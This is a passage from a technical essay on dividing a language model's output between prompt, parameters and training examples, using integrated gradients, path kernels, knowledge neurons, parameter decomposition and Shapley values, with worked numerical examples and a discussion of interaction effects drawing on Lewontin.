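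The formula also fails for transformers, the design behind most language models, because their skip connections let the input reach the output without passing through a layer's weights. For example, y = x + w·x also outputs 3 when x = 2 and w = 0.5. Gradient times input is still 3, but gradient times weight is only 1. On the line from zero, where α scales both x and w, the output is 2α + α², and x gets 2.5 while w gets 0.5. Attention complicates this further because it uses softmax to decide how much each position draws on the others. Scaling the weights changes how concentrated this distribution is, so the output doesn't grow as a power of α.

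Integrated gradients could still divide a transformer's output between prompt and parameters, because completeness doesn't require the output to follow such a formula. With all parameters at zero, every token has a logit of 0, so the baseline is a uniform prediction over the vocabulary, and the shares divide the increase from that baseline. However, the analyst would have to decide whether the embedding of "France" counts as input or as part of the parameters.

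Normalisation causes a stranger problem, because it can make the scores of a neuron's incoming weights cancel out. Tanaka and colleagues consider a neuron with batch normalisation, which subtracts the average of the neuron's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the neuron's incoming weights doubles its values, their average and their standard deviation, so the normalised result stays the same. Since scaling these weights together doesn't change the output, their scores, each a weight multiplied by its slope, must add up to zero, though individual scores can be positive or negative.

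The same applies to many transformers. Suppose a model normalises the vector that enters each layer and the one from which it calculates the logits. If we double the embeddings and every weight and bias that adds directly to the vectors passed between layers, those vectors double, and normalisation undoes the change (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The scores of all these parameters therefore add up to zero, although the model could not predict anything without them. Moving along a line from zero does not help, because the scores also add up to zero at every later point on the line. The output changes only very close to zero, where normalisation no longer cancels the change in scale.

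Zero is an odd baseline for weights anyway. If both weights in the small network were zero, the slopes along both would also be zero, and gradient descent could never change the weights. Training has to start from other values, and using those as the baseline changes the shares. If w₁ had started at 1 and w₂ at 0.5, only w₁ would have changed in training. With x still starting at 0, the straight line would credit x with 2, w₁ with 1 and w₂ with nothing, instead of 1 to each. This line still depends only on the first and last values of the weights. One could instead follow the weights through the actual steps of training.

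## Crediting training instead, with the prompt held fixed

Integrated gradients moves the input and holds the parameters fixed. We can also do the reverse: keep the prompt as it is and move the parameters from θ0, their values before training, to their final values θ. Write θ(t) for the route they took in training, with t running from 0 to T. The proof of completeness carries over, with parameters in place of features, and gives

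f(x; θ) − f(x; θ0) = ∫₀ᵀ Σⱼ ∂f(x; θ(t))/∂θⱼ × dθⱼ/dt dt

Each parameter's share is its own term, integrated over training. The prompt has no term because it does not move.

### From parameters to training examples

The formula holds for any smooth route from θ0 to θ. In training, however, it is the examples that push the parameters along, and Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, passed the credit on to them. Suppose the loss L is a sum of terms, one for each training example xᵢ, that measure how wrong the model is on that example. Gradient descent moves each parameter against the slope of the loss. If the steps are infinitely small, then

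dθⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂θⱼ = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ × ∂f(xᵢ; θ)/∂θⱼ

Here L′ᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the model's output on it. If the loss is half the squared error, L′ᵢ is simply the output minus the correct answer. Now substitute this into the first formula and sum over the parameters before summing over the examples:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ L′ᵢ(t) × Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x; θ(t))/∂θⱼ × ∂f(xᵢ; θ(t))/∂θⱼ

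Kₜ is the tangent kernel. It is large when the same small changes to the parameters would raise the output on both x and xᵢ, and zero when the two outputs depend on different parameters. Its integral over training is the path kernel:

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos writes example i's credit as aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel. So an example gets a lot of credit if the model was far off on it and correcting the error also changed the output on the prompt.

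Two inputs can be similar in this sense without looking alike. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a network to tell points on a circle from points inside it. For several test points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance were a mix of both classes, but most of the 100 nearest by the trained network's tangent kernel had the same label as the test point.

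### Comparison with integrated gradients

| | Integrated gradients | Training path |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The input | The parameters |
| What stays fixed | The trained parameters | The prompt |
| Path | A straight line that the analyst chooses | The route the parameters took in training |
| Who receives credit | Prompt tokens | Parameters or training examples |
| What is left over | The trained model's output on the baseline | The untrained model's output on the same prompt |

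Suppose a language model gives all tokens roughly equal probability before training. The remainder for "Paris" is then the maximum-entropy log-probability from earlier, about −11.8. If the trained model's log-probability is −0.2, training gets a credit of 11.6 and the prompt, "The capital of France is", gets none. The prompt still matters, since it enters every value of the kernel and another prompt would change every credit. It gets no credit because it is held fixed, as the parameters are in integrated gradients.

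The remainder can also help determine the trained model's answer. Guo and colleagues trained a network with six ReLU neurons to output 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, a neuron responded only to inputs above 2, so training never changed its parameters. That network did worse on test inputs than one with all six neurons active in training. At x = 3, the untrained neuron contributes exactly what it did before training, so its whole effect is in the remainder.

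### One training example, then two

Suppose the model f = w·x starts at w = 0.5 and is trained on one example, x = 1 and y = 2, with half the squared error as the loss. L′ is w − 2, so w rises at a rate of 2 − w and approaches 2. The prompt is x = 3.

The output's slope along w is 3 on the prompt and 1 on the training example, so the tangent kernel is 3 × 1 = 3 throughout. The example's credit is the integral of (2 − w) × 3. Since 2 − w is the speed of w, this is 3 times the total change in w, or 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The untrained model's output on the prompt was 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, which is the trained model's output. (Integrated gradients from zero would give all 6 to x, so the two sets of credits overlap.)

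Domingos notes that for linear models the path kernel reduces to the dot product of the two inputs, which is 3 here. Strictly, the path kernel is this dot product multiplied by the length of training, T. At T = 5 the path kernel is 15 and the coefficient a is about 0.298, while at T = 10 they are 30 and 0.150. Their product barely changes, from 4.47 to 4.50, so only the product is worth reading as credit.

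We can add a second example, x = 2, y = 4, which w = 2 also fits. The output at x = 3 is still 6, but the first example gets a credit of 0.9 and the second gets 3.6. If we removed either one and trained again, w would still approach 2 and the output would still be 6. The credits therefore describe how this training run raised the output, but they don't predict what the output would be if we removed an example.

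Examples that disagree cause a worse problem. Suppose the two examples are x = 1, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 3. Training again settles at w = 2, where the first example pulls w down as hard as the second pulls it up, and neither pull ever stops. For the prompt x = 3, each further unit of training time adds 3 to the second example's credit and subtracts 3 from the first's, while the model stays the same. Such disagreement is normal for a language model because the same words can have many different continuations. Real training runs end, so the credits stay finite, but their size can depend on how long training continued after the model settled.

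### Whether a trained network is a kernel machine

A kernel machine predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to the training examples. It multiplies each similarity by a learned coefficient, sums the results and adds a constant. Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines. He thought this cast doubt on the common view that they discover new representations of the data.

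In the theorem, both the coefficients aᵢ and the remainder f(x; θ0) depend on x, as Domingos remarks, whereas a kernel machine uses the same coefficients and constant for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to stop at the integral, before splitting it into a coefficient and a path kernel. They point out that the output's rate of change at a given moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

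I think this objection weakens the claim about representations more than it weakens the credits, which add up correctly whether or not the coefficients depend on x.

The kernel also depends heavily on things that receive no credit. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) used the tangent kernel of a network with random weights to compare images of handwritten 1s and 7s, which the network itself could not tell apart. A regression on these similarities, fitted to 1,000 training images, was right about 99 percent of the time. Calder finds it plausible that the kernel's power comes solely from the network's architecture. One easy pair of digits can't establish that, and a second test, on photographs of birds and cats, used a network that was already mostly trained. Still, if the architecture largely determines which examples count as similar, it also largely determines which training examples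 get credit, though it receives none itself.

### Finite steps

The theorem requires a model whose output is differentiable in its parameters, a differentiable loss that adds up over examples, and infinitely small steps. Training in practice always violates the last condition. Domingos considers the approximation generally good because learning rates, which set the size of the steps, have to be small anyway (for example, 0.001). Courtois and colleagues show that the error is at most an unknown constant times the sum of the squared learning rates. For 1,000 steps, this sum is 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 10 at a learning rate of 0.1.

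The error arises because the output's slope changes during a training step. Let f = w²·x with x = 3, and suppose one step takes w from 1 to 1.5. The output rises from 3 to 6.75, a gain of 3.75. The slope with respect to w at the start of the step is 6, which predicts a gain of 6 × 0.5 = 3. The average slope over the step is 7.5, which gives the correct gain of 7.5 × 0.5 = 3.75.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses this average. For each step, it takes the training examples' gradients at the starting parameters, because gradient descent calculated them there, and averages the prompt's gradient along the straight line to the next parameters. Each step is then a small integrated gradients calculation with parameters as the features. The credits and the remainder add up exactly to the output for steps of any size.

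They tested this on a small network that sorted points in 100 dimensions into three classes. With 100 points on the line for each step, the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one point per step, which is equivalent to the earlier approximation, gave a poor match, so they used 200 to get a close one. In the three-class task, the training points with the largest kernel values weren't simply the nearest ones. Some training points near a class boundary counted for slightly more than others in their class. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the network still misclassifying those points late in training.

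In general their result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if L′ᵢ stays constant through training and the untrained model gives the same output for every input. The first condition holds if the outputs are log-probabilities and the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, because L′ᵢ is then always −1. They meet the second condition by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training. With ten classes, the remainder is then log(1/10), about −2.3, for every image, so the credits contain everything specific to an image. The drawback is that the kernel treats training images differently from new ones, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that its output may not be continuous.

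*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) generalises the decomposition and argues that existing methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data implicitly rely on it.

### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Most networks learn from random batches of examples, with optimisers that use more than the current gradient. Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so an example keeps affecting parameter updates after its batch has passed. Adam also rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients.

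Guo and colleagues prove versions of Domingos's theorem for these methods. Under momentum, an example's influence decays exponentially over time, and under Adam, the kernel gives less weight to parameters whose gradients have been large. The formulas are approximate, with an error on the order of the learning rate η for plain random batches and √η for Adam. At η = 0.0001, these are 0.0001 and 0.01, again times an unknown constant. The formulas give the expected output over the random choice of batches, and the proofs assume smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

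An average over possible training runs is of limited use for explaining one output of one model. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead extends the exact version to AdamW, a common variant of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It follows the batches the model actually saw and scores every combination of parameter, training example and step, with a separate share for weight decay. Adding up the scores in different ways gives credit by layer, example or stage of training.

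They checked how often the sum gave the same classification as the trained model, with 10 or 100 points per step:

| Model and task | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small transformer, modular addition | 74.8% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.8% | 100% |

Eichin and colleagues also tested whether the scores are useful, which adding up doesn't guarantee. They left the digit network's output layer intact and deleted between 70 and 99 percent of the other weights, keeping those with the highest scores. The accuracy was competitive with that of an established method that retrains the network as it deletes weights, and the outputs stayed closer to the original network's. The scores for training examples did less well at predicting the effect of changes to the training data. They were about level with the existing method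 TracIn and slightly behind another, TRAK, and none of the methods did well. This fits the case of the two agreeing examples, where the credit was completely different from the effect of removal. Eichin and colleagues say their framework isn't designed to give causal explanations.

### What prevents the calculation for a large language model

The exact method needs the parameters at every step of training. EuroLLM-1.7B, which Eichin and colleagues use as a test case, is small by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters. Its training used 4 trillion tokens in batches of 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which comes to about 318,000 steps. At two bytes per parameter, saving the model after every step would take more than 1,000 terabytes.

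Someone would then have to calculate the prompt's gradient at 100 points for each step, or about 32 million times for a single predicted token. Dividing the credit among training sequences would also require a separate gradient of 1.7 billion numbers for each of nearly a billion sequences. A new prompt would require going through the whole path again. Repeating the training run would avoid storing the checkpoints, but it would require having all the data in the original order and choosing the prompts in advance.

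An analyst who only wants credit by layer or by step can save work by summing the examples' gradients before comparing the sum with the prompt. Leaving out steps that hardly matter also saves work. For the digit network, Eichin and colleagues could drop almost half of the steps and still reproduce most predictions.

For EuroLLM they had 37 saved checkpoints. At each one they took a single training step on a new batch with the same mix of languages as the original batches, then divided the resulting change in the loss on other text among the parameters. This took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100 GPU. The loss changed by an average of −0.000605, and the scores reproduced the change with an average error of less than 0.01 percent. In these scores, most of the early improvement came from the layers that process each position separately, and more of the later improvement came from attention.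 But these are 37 simulated steps out of hundreds of thousands, and the scores explain small changes in the loss on a batch of text, so they can't be added up to get the model's log-probability for "Paris".

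## Methods that locate a language model's answer in its weights

Crediting the training path requires a record of training, but other methods need only the finished model. They keep the prompt fixed and search the model for the parts that produce its answer, such as single neurons or groups of weights.

Researchers often describe this as attributing answers to parameters, but many of the methods score activations instead, which the model recalculates for every prompt. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) introduces the task as attributing "the important parameters for final predictions", yet the methods it then lists score hidden states, neurons and attention weights. (Despite their name, attention weights are activations too, because the model calculates them from the prompt.)

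### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons that make BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, complete "The capital of Ireland is __" with "Dublin". Each of BERT's 12 layers has a feed-forward block with 3,072 neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine its activation, which is how strongly it responds to the vector at a given position. The block multiplies this activation by the neuron's outgoing weights, a list of 768 numbers, and adds the result to its output.

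Dai and colleagues scored these neurons with integrated gradients. They kept the prompt and parameters fixed and moved a neuron's activation aᵢ from a baseline of zero to its actual value:

credit to neuron i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(α·aᵢ)/∂aᵢ dα

P is the probability of the correct answer. Since the formula varies only one activation, the integral equals P(aᵢ) − P(0), which is the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero. Each neuron's score comes from a separate comparison, so the scores don't have to add up to any total.

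The test covered 27,738 facts with 34 types of relation, such as capital or place of birth. For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across differently worded prompts, adjusting the cut-off so that between two and five remained on average. Two facts of the same type shared an average of 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons", and facts of different types shared almost none.

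Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 percent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect. The drop is weak evidence because neurons score highly when setting them to zero lowers the probability, so it largely follows from how they were selected. Doubling is a better test because the integral used in the score doesn't go beyond the actual activation.

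Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half.

These experiments assign credit to activations, but that credit is closely connected to parameters. A neuron adds its activation times its outgoing weights to the layer's output, so halving the activation has the same effect as halving those weights at that position. The score could equally well be credit for the outgoing weights, or for the incoming weights and the prompt that together produced the activation.

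Dai and colleagues changed parameters only when they edited facts. For each fact, they edited the outgoing weights of about four neurons, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, and never when they edited random neurons. Random neurons are a weak baseline, though, because editing the outgoing weights of a neuron that is inactive on the prompt does not change the output.

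### Whether the neurons store knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar, using sentences that require "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun.

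Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and they describe what feed-forward blocks store as "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

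Niu and colleagues also object that the neurons rarely determine the answer. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2 percent of the grammatical choices. They also cite tests in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and the facts. These results are compatible with the average fall of 29 percent in the answer's probability, because an answer that drops from a probability of 0.9 to 0.64 is still the most likely.

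Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes feed-forward weights directly and succeeds much more often. After Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A successful edit can therefore change the response to particular words without changing the fact everywhere the model uses it. These results are a reason not to call the neurons the place where the fact is stored, though they don't show that the credit was wrong for the original prompt.

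### Writing the weights as a sum

One fact may depend on many weights, and one weight may serve many facts. Suppose f = 5x₁ + x₂ and the only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both weights affect both outputs, but we can write the weights (5, 1) as the sum of (3, 3) and (2, −2):

| Input | Output from (3, 3) | Output from (2, −2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

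Each input now needs only one of the two components, and removing the other changes nothing.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that searches for such sums, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component has a value for every parameter in the network, so it can span several layers. The method trains the components as follows:

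1. It adjusts them so that their sum matches the network's parameters θ.
2. For each input, it scores every component using the output's gradient along the parameters.
3. It adds up only the highest-scoring components, runs the network with this sum as its weights, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original.
4. It penalises components that involve more layers or more complicated matrices than they need.

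This method assigns credit to groups of parameters, called components. For a single output, a component's gradient score is found by multiplying each of its values by the output's gradient with respect to the corresponding parameter, then adding the results. If the components add up to the full parameter vector θ, their scores add up to the sum of every parameter times its gradient. In a simple ReLU network without biases, each layer's part of that sum equals the whole output, so with two layers the components' scores add up to twice the output. This double counting is harmless because the method uses the scores only to choose components.

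Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first represented more features than its narrow layer had dimensions, the second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method found the known mechanisms in all three networks with a small error. The researchers kept all the biases together as one component that is always active.

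The method does not scale well because each component takes as much memory as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller pieces, each a rank-one part of one weight matrix, which responds to a single input direction and writes to a single output direction. It also replaces gradient scores with a second network, which predicts a "causal importance" between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output should stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero. This version succeeded on two harder toy networks where the original method struggled.

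Causal importances indicate how far one can shrink each piece without changing the result. They don't have to add up to any total, so they aren't shares of the output.

### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It decomposed the model's 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, and left out the embedding and scoring matrices. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces but ended up using about 10,000, and each position in a text needed an average of 205.

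They also replaced some of the random shrinking with a search for the most damaging combination. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that always removes them together could classify both as unnecessary, even though removing either one alone shifts the score by 3.

A more extreme way to cheat is to invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and to mark all the other components as unnecessary for that text. This would match every output but reveal nothing about how the model works. The cheat fails if the output must also stay the same when some of the other components remain.

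Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well different selections of pieces predict text. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows when in training the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full size | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each shrunk at random within its limit | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
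| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The small increases in loss matter because, late in training, even small improvements take a great deal of computation. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training.

The decomposition also fails under a thorough search for damaging combinations of unused pieces. Its predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 steps of search and by 40.2 after 320 steps, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical predictions). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, singles out this weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but don't know how much to require, since a search that can combine any unused pieces can also exploit random noise in them.

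In one of their examples, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after the prompt "The princess lost". They looked for the pieces that matter to this prediction and kept 150. Shrinking every piece to its importance raised the probability to 1.000, but the most damaging combination they found lowered it to 0.443. Because the original model was much less certain than 1.000, the pieces that were shrunk must include some that count against "her". The rise to 1.000 therefore does not mean that the 150 pieces explain the prediction especially well.

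Bushnaq and colleagues trace how these pieces affect one another by multiplying gradients by each piece's activation, which measures how strongly the prompt activates it. The links in the resulting diagrams therefore represent credit assigned to activations, although the pieces are made of parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that responds to the start of emoticons, so that it raised the score for "o" and the model produced surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. They say they deliberately picked an easy case.

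### One form with different players

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that feature, data and component attribution have the same form. Each gives scores for one output, and they differ mainly in whether they score input features, training examples or parts of the model. They also share techniques. Researchers have applied Shapley values to all three, and both integrated gradients and TracIn, which credits training examples, add up gradients along a path.

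The common form is easy to confirm with another example from Bushnaq and colleagues. After "< u, v", their model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both leaves 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but these four numbers are enough to do so:

| Order of restoring | First piece adds | Second piece adds |
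|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.197 | 0.304 |
| Second, then first | 0.389 | 0.112 |
| Average | 0.293 | 0.208 |

The shares add up to 0.501, which is the full probability minus the baseline output of 0.046. The calculation is the same as for two prompt tokens.

Changing the players also changes what stays fixed and what the baseline is, however:

| Method | Players | Held fixed | Baseline |
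|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Prompt tokens | Parameters | Another prompt |
| Data Shapley | Training examples | Prompt and training procedure | A model trained on none of the examples |
| TracIn | Training examples | Prompt and training path | The initial model |
| Knowledge neurons | Activations | Prompt and parameters | An activation of zero |
| Causal tracing | Hidden states | Parameters | The states from a corrupted prompt |
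| Parameter decomposition | Groups of parameters | Prompt | The model without those groups |

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training examples by retraining the model on different subsets of them, so every parameter can adapt to the absence of an example. If we remove part of a finished model, the remaining weights keep the values they learned alongside it. Grabska-Barwińska removed biases with and without retraining and found that the difference can be large.

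Unlike tokens and training examples, model parts also act one after another. An analyst can change one token and leave the others alone, but changing an early neuron changes the activations of later ones. In the princess example, information about the word's gender passes through a feed-forward part in the first layer and an attention part in the last, so an analyst can credit both with the same effect on "her".

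Lundstrom and colleagues describe conductance, a method that avoids double counting within a layer. Like integrated gradients, it moves the prompt from a baseline to the actual input, and it credits each neuron with the change in output that flows through it. By the chain rule, the credits in one layer of a simple network add up to the total change in output. The credits in the next layer also add up to that total, so an analyst still has to choose a layer before dividing the credit.

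Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the calculations share a form, and they acknowledge that "path" can mean different things in different methods. But two scores with the same formula can't be compared directly if one comes from retraining a model and the other from removing part of it.

### What replaces a removed part

Running a model without one of its neurons requires putting something in the neuron's place, just as removing a word requires a replacement. In both cases, the choice of replacement affects the credit.

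The replacement value, or baseline, is usually zero. Braun and colleagues call the vector in which every parameter is zero a "null mechanism", because it does nothing. Zero is less neutral for an activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the current prompt and 5 on average, and each unit of activation adds 2 to the score for "Paris". The neuron gets a credit of 12 if the baseline is zero, but 2 if the baseline is its average activation. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a version of the knowledge neuron formula in which the baseline activation can be any value, so the analyst has to choose one.

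The bracket example contains a case of this. Removing all but one of the selected attention output pieces in the last layer lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this piece mainly keeps activations at their typical size and has little to do with brackets. If so, replacing it with zero would give it a lot of credit on almost any prompt, while replacing it with its average contribution would give it little.

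Causal tracing runs the model on a normal prompt and on a second version with random noise added to the key words. It then resets one hidden state in the noisy run to its normal value and credits that state according to how far this restores the original answer. A different second version would change this credit, just as a different baseline changes the credit given to prompt tokens. The parameters never change, so they receive no credit, even though the developers of ROME used causal tracing to decide which weights to edit. Niu and colleagues cite later work that found discrepancies between the tracing results and the effects of those edits.

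The state of the rest of the model matters too. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the selected attention output pieces in the second layer and measured the probability of ">" in three versions of the model:

| Rest of the model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| Each piece shrunk to its importance | About 1.000 | About 1.000 |
| Most damaging combination | Not reported | 0.021 |

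These pieces are essential in the complete model but make no difference in the second version, so an analyst who worked only with the second version would give them no credit.

The replacement could also be the weights' values before training. The components in parameter decomposition add up to θ, which includes what remains of the random initial values θ0, so replacing a component with zeros removes more than training contributed. Decomposing θ − θ0 instead would credit only what training changed, but removing every component would then leave the initial model, and its output on the prompt would become the baseline.

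## Why credit for prompt and training cannot simply be added

Integrated gradients credits the prompt while the trained parameters stay fixed, and the training-path method credits training while the prompt stays fixed. The two results usually can't be reported as the prompt's share and training's share of one total, because they don't add up to it.

Take the model f = w·x again, with an actual input of 3 and a baseline of 1, and suppose training raised w from 0.5 to 2. These values give four possible outputs:

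| | Initial model, w = 0.5 | Trained model, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline input, x = 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Actual input, x = 3 | 1.5 | 6 |

The output rises by 5.5 from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the input adds 1, and changing only the parameter adds 1.5. The remaining 3 is the interaction, which appears only when both change. The output is the area of a rectangle x wide and w high. Widening the rectangle adds a strip with an area of 1, and making it taller adds a strip with an area of 1.5. Doing both also fills in the corner between the strips, which has an area of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

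Integrated gradients compares the two outputs of the trained model and credits the input with 6 − 2 = 4. The training-path method compares the two outputs on the actual input and credits training with 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The two credits add up to 8.5, which is 3 too much. Each method changes one factor while holding the other at its final value, so each credit includes the whole interaction.

For any model, the interaction is

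f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ) − f(x; θ0) + f(x′; θ0)

and the two credits always add up to the total change plus this amount. They add up correctly when the interaction is zero, as in f = x + b when training changes only b. We can also get the right total by following one route through the table. Training the model first and then changing the input gives 1.5 + 4, and the opposite order gives 1 + 4.5. The excess comes from combining the last steps of two different routes.

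The interaction can also be negative. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its staff handbook, and an employee's prompt quotes the relevant page. Here θ0 is the model before fine-tuning. In this invented example, the log-probability of the right answer is −8 without fine-tuning or the quotation, −1 with either one alone and −0.5 with both. The total change is 7.5, but integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to the quotation and the training-path method assigns 0.5 to fine-tuning, which leaves 6.5 unaccounted for.

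### How much of "Paris" is interaction

If an untrained language model gives every token about the same probability after any prompt, the earlier invented log-probabilities for "Paris" produce this table:

| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | −11.8 | −10.2 |
| "The capital of France is" | −11.8 | −0.2 |

The prompt alone adds nothing, training alone adds 1.6, and their interaction adds the other 10 of the total 11.6. Integrated gradients therefore divides only the interaction among the five words. This is true of any model whose output did not depend on the prompt before training, such as the networks whose last layer Bell and colleagues set to zero.

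A real model with random weights does respond to its prompt, but it has not yet learned to connect "France" with "Paris", so we have no reason to expect the response to favour the right answer. The size of that response has to be measured. Anyone with a copy of the model from before training can find the interaction with four runs, one for each cell.

The effect of training alone and the interaction also depend on the baseline. If the baseline replaces only "France", the trained model's baseline output is −5.2. Training alone then adds 6.6, and the interaction falls to 5, although neither model has changed.

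Interaction also depends on the scale of the output. The logarithm of w·x is log w + log x, which has no interaction. In base 2, the input's credit is log 3, or 1.58, and training's is log 4, or 2, which add up to the full change of 3.58. But no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can remove the interaction in the "Paris" table, because the prompt will still have no effect before training and some effect after it.

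### Bricks and mortar

Biologists have argued about a similar question, how much of an organism's height is due to its genes and how much to its environment. Lewontin argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that this question has no answer for an individual. If causes interact, he considers it "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to their contributions to a single event.

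His example is two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. In the same way, we can't say how much of a plant's height came from fertiliser and how much from water.

In the first table, this argument applies most clearly to the interaction of 3, which neither the input nor training can produce alone. But it also casts doubt on crediting the input alone for the 1 it adds without training, because that 1 depends on the initial value of w. If w had started at 0, changing the input alone would have added nothing.

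*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010, originally 1988) contrasts such cases with a particle that both gravity and electricity accelerate. Physics has a law for each force, so it makes sense to ask which contributes more. *Comparing apples with oranges* (Northcott, 2005) reports Sober's conjecture that causes must be commensurable in how they produce their effects before we can ask how much each contributes. Prompts and parameters, like genes and environment, have no common unit.

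Northcott thinks a common unit is neither necessary nor sufficient. He imagines two lightning bolts that strike a pool of chemicals together and set off a reaction that neither could cause alone. We can measure both bolts in units of energy, but the larger one deserves no more credit for the reaction. In his other example, a dog moves towards its owner because the owner calls and a gust of wind blows it along. A call and a gust have no common unit, but we can still compare how far each moves the dog. Northcott's criterion is separability, which means that at least one cause can produce some of the effect without the other.

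The "Paris" example is similar to the lightning bolts example, since the prompt does nothing alone and training does little. But even when the input and training each have an effect alone, those separate effects don't determine how to divide the credit. In the model f = w·x, for example, each produces some change alone, but more than half of the total change requires both.

Lewontin proposed studying the norm of reaction instead, which is a table of outcomes for different combinations of genes and environment. The two-by-two tables above are small examples. An analyst who reports all four outputs gives readers everything they need to calculate any division of the total, and doesn't have to defend a particular one.

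### Splitting the interaction equally

Shapley values do give an answer, because they are defined for any set of players, including the input and training:

| Order of change | Input adds | Training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input, then training | 1 | 4.5 |
| Training, then input | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3 |

Each player gets what it adds alone plus half of the interaction, and the shares add up to 5.5. Integrated gradients gives the same shares if w and x move together on a straight line from their starting values, because the two methods agree on products. For "Paris", the prompt gets 5 and training gets 6.6.

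The equal split follows from the axioms. Linearity lets us separate the total into the effect of the input alone, the effect of training alone and the effect that requires both. In this last part, either player alone produces 0 and the two together produce 3. Swapping them changes nothing, so symmetry requires equal shares. The two lightning bolts would also get half each, despite their different sizes.

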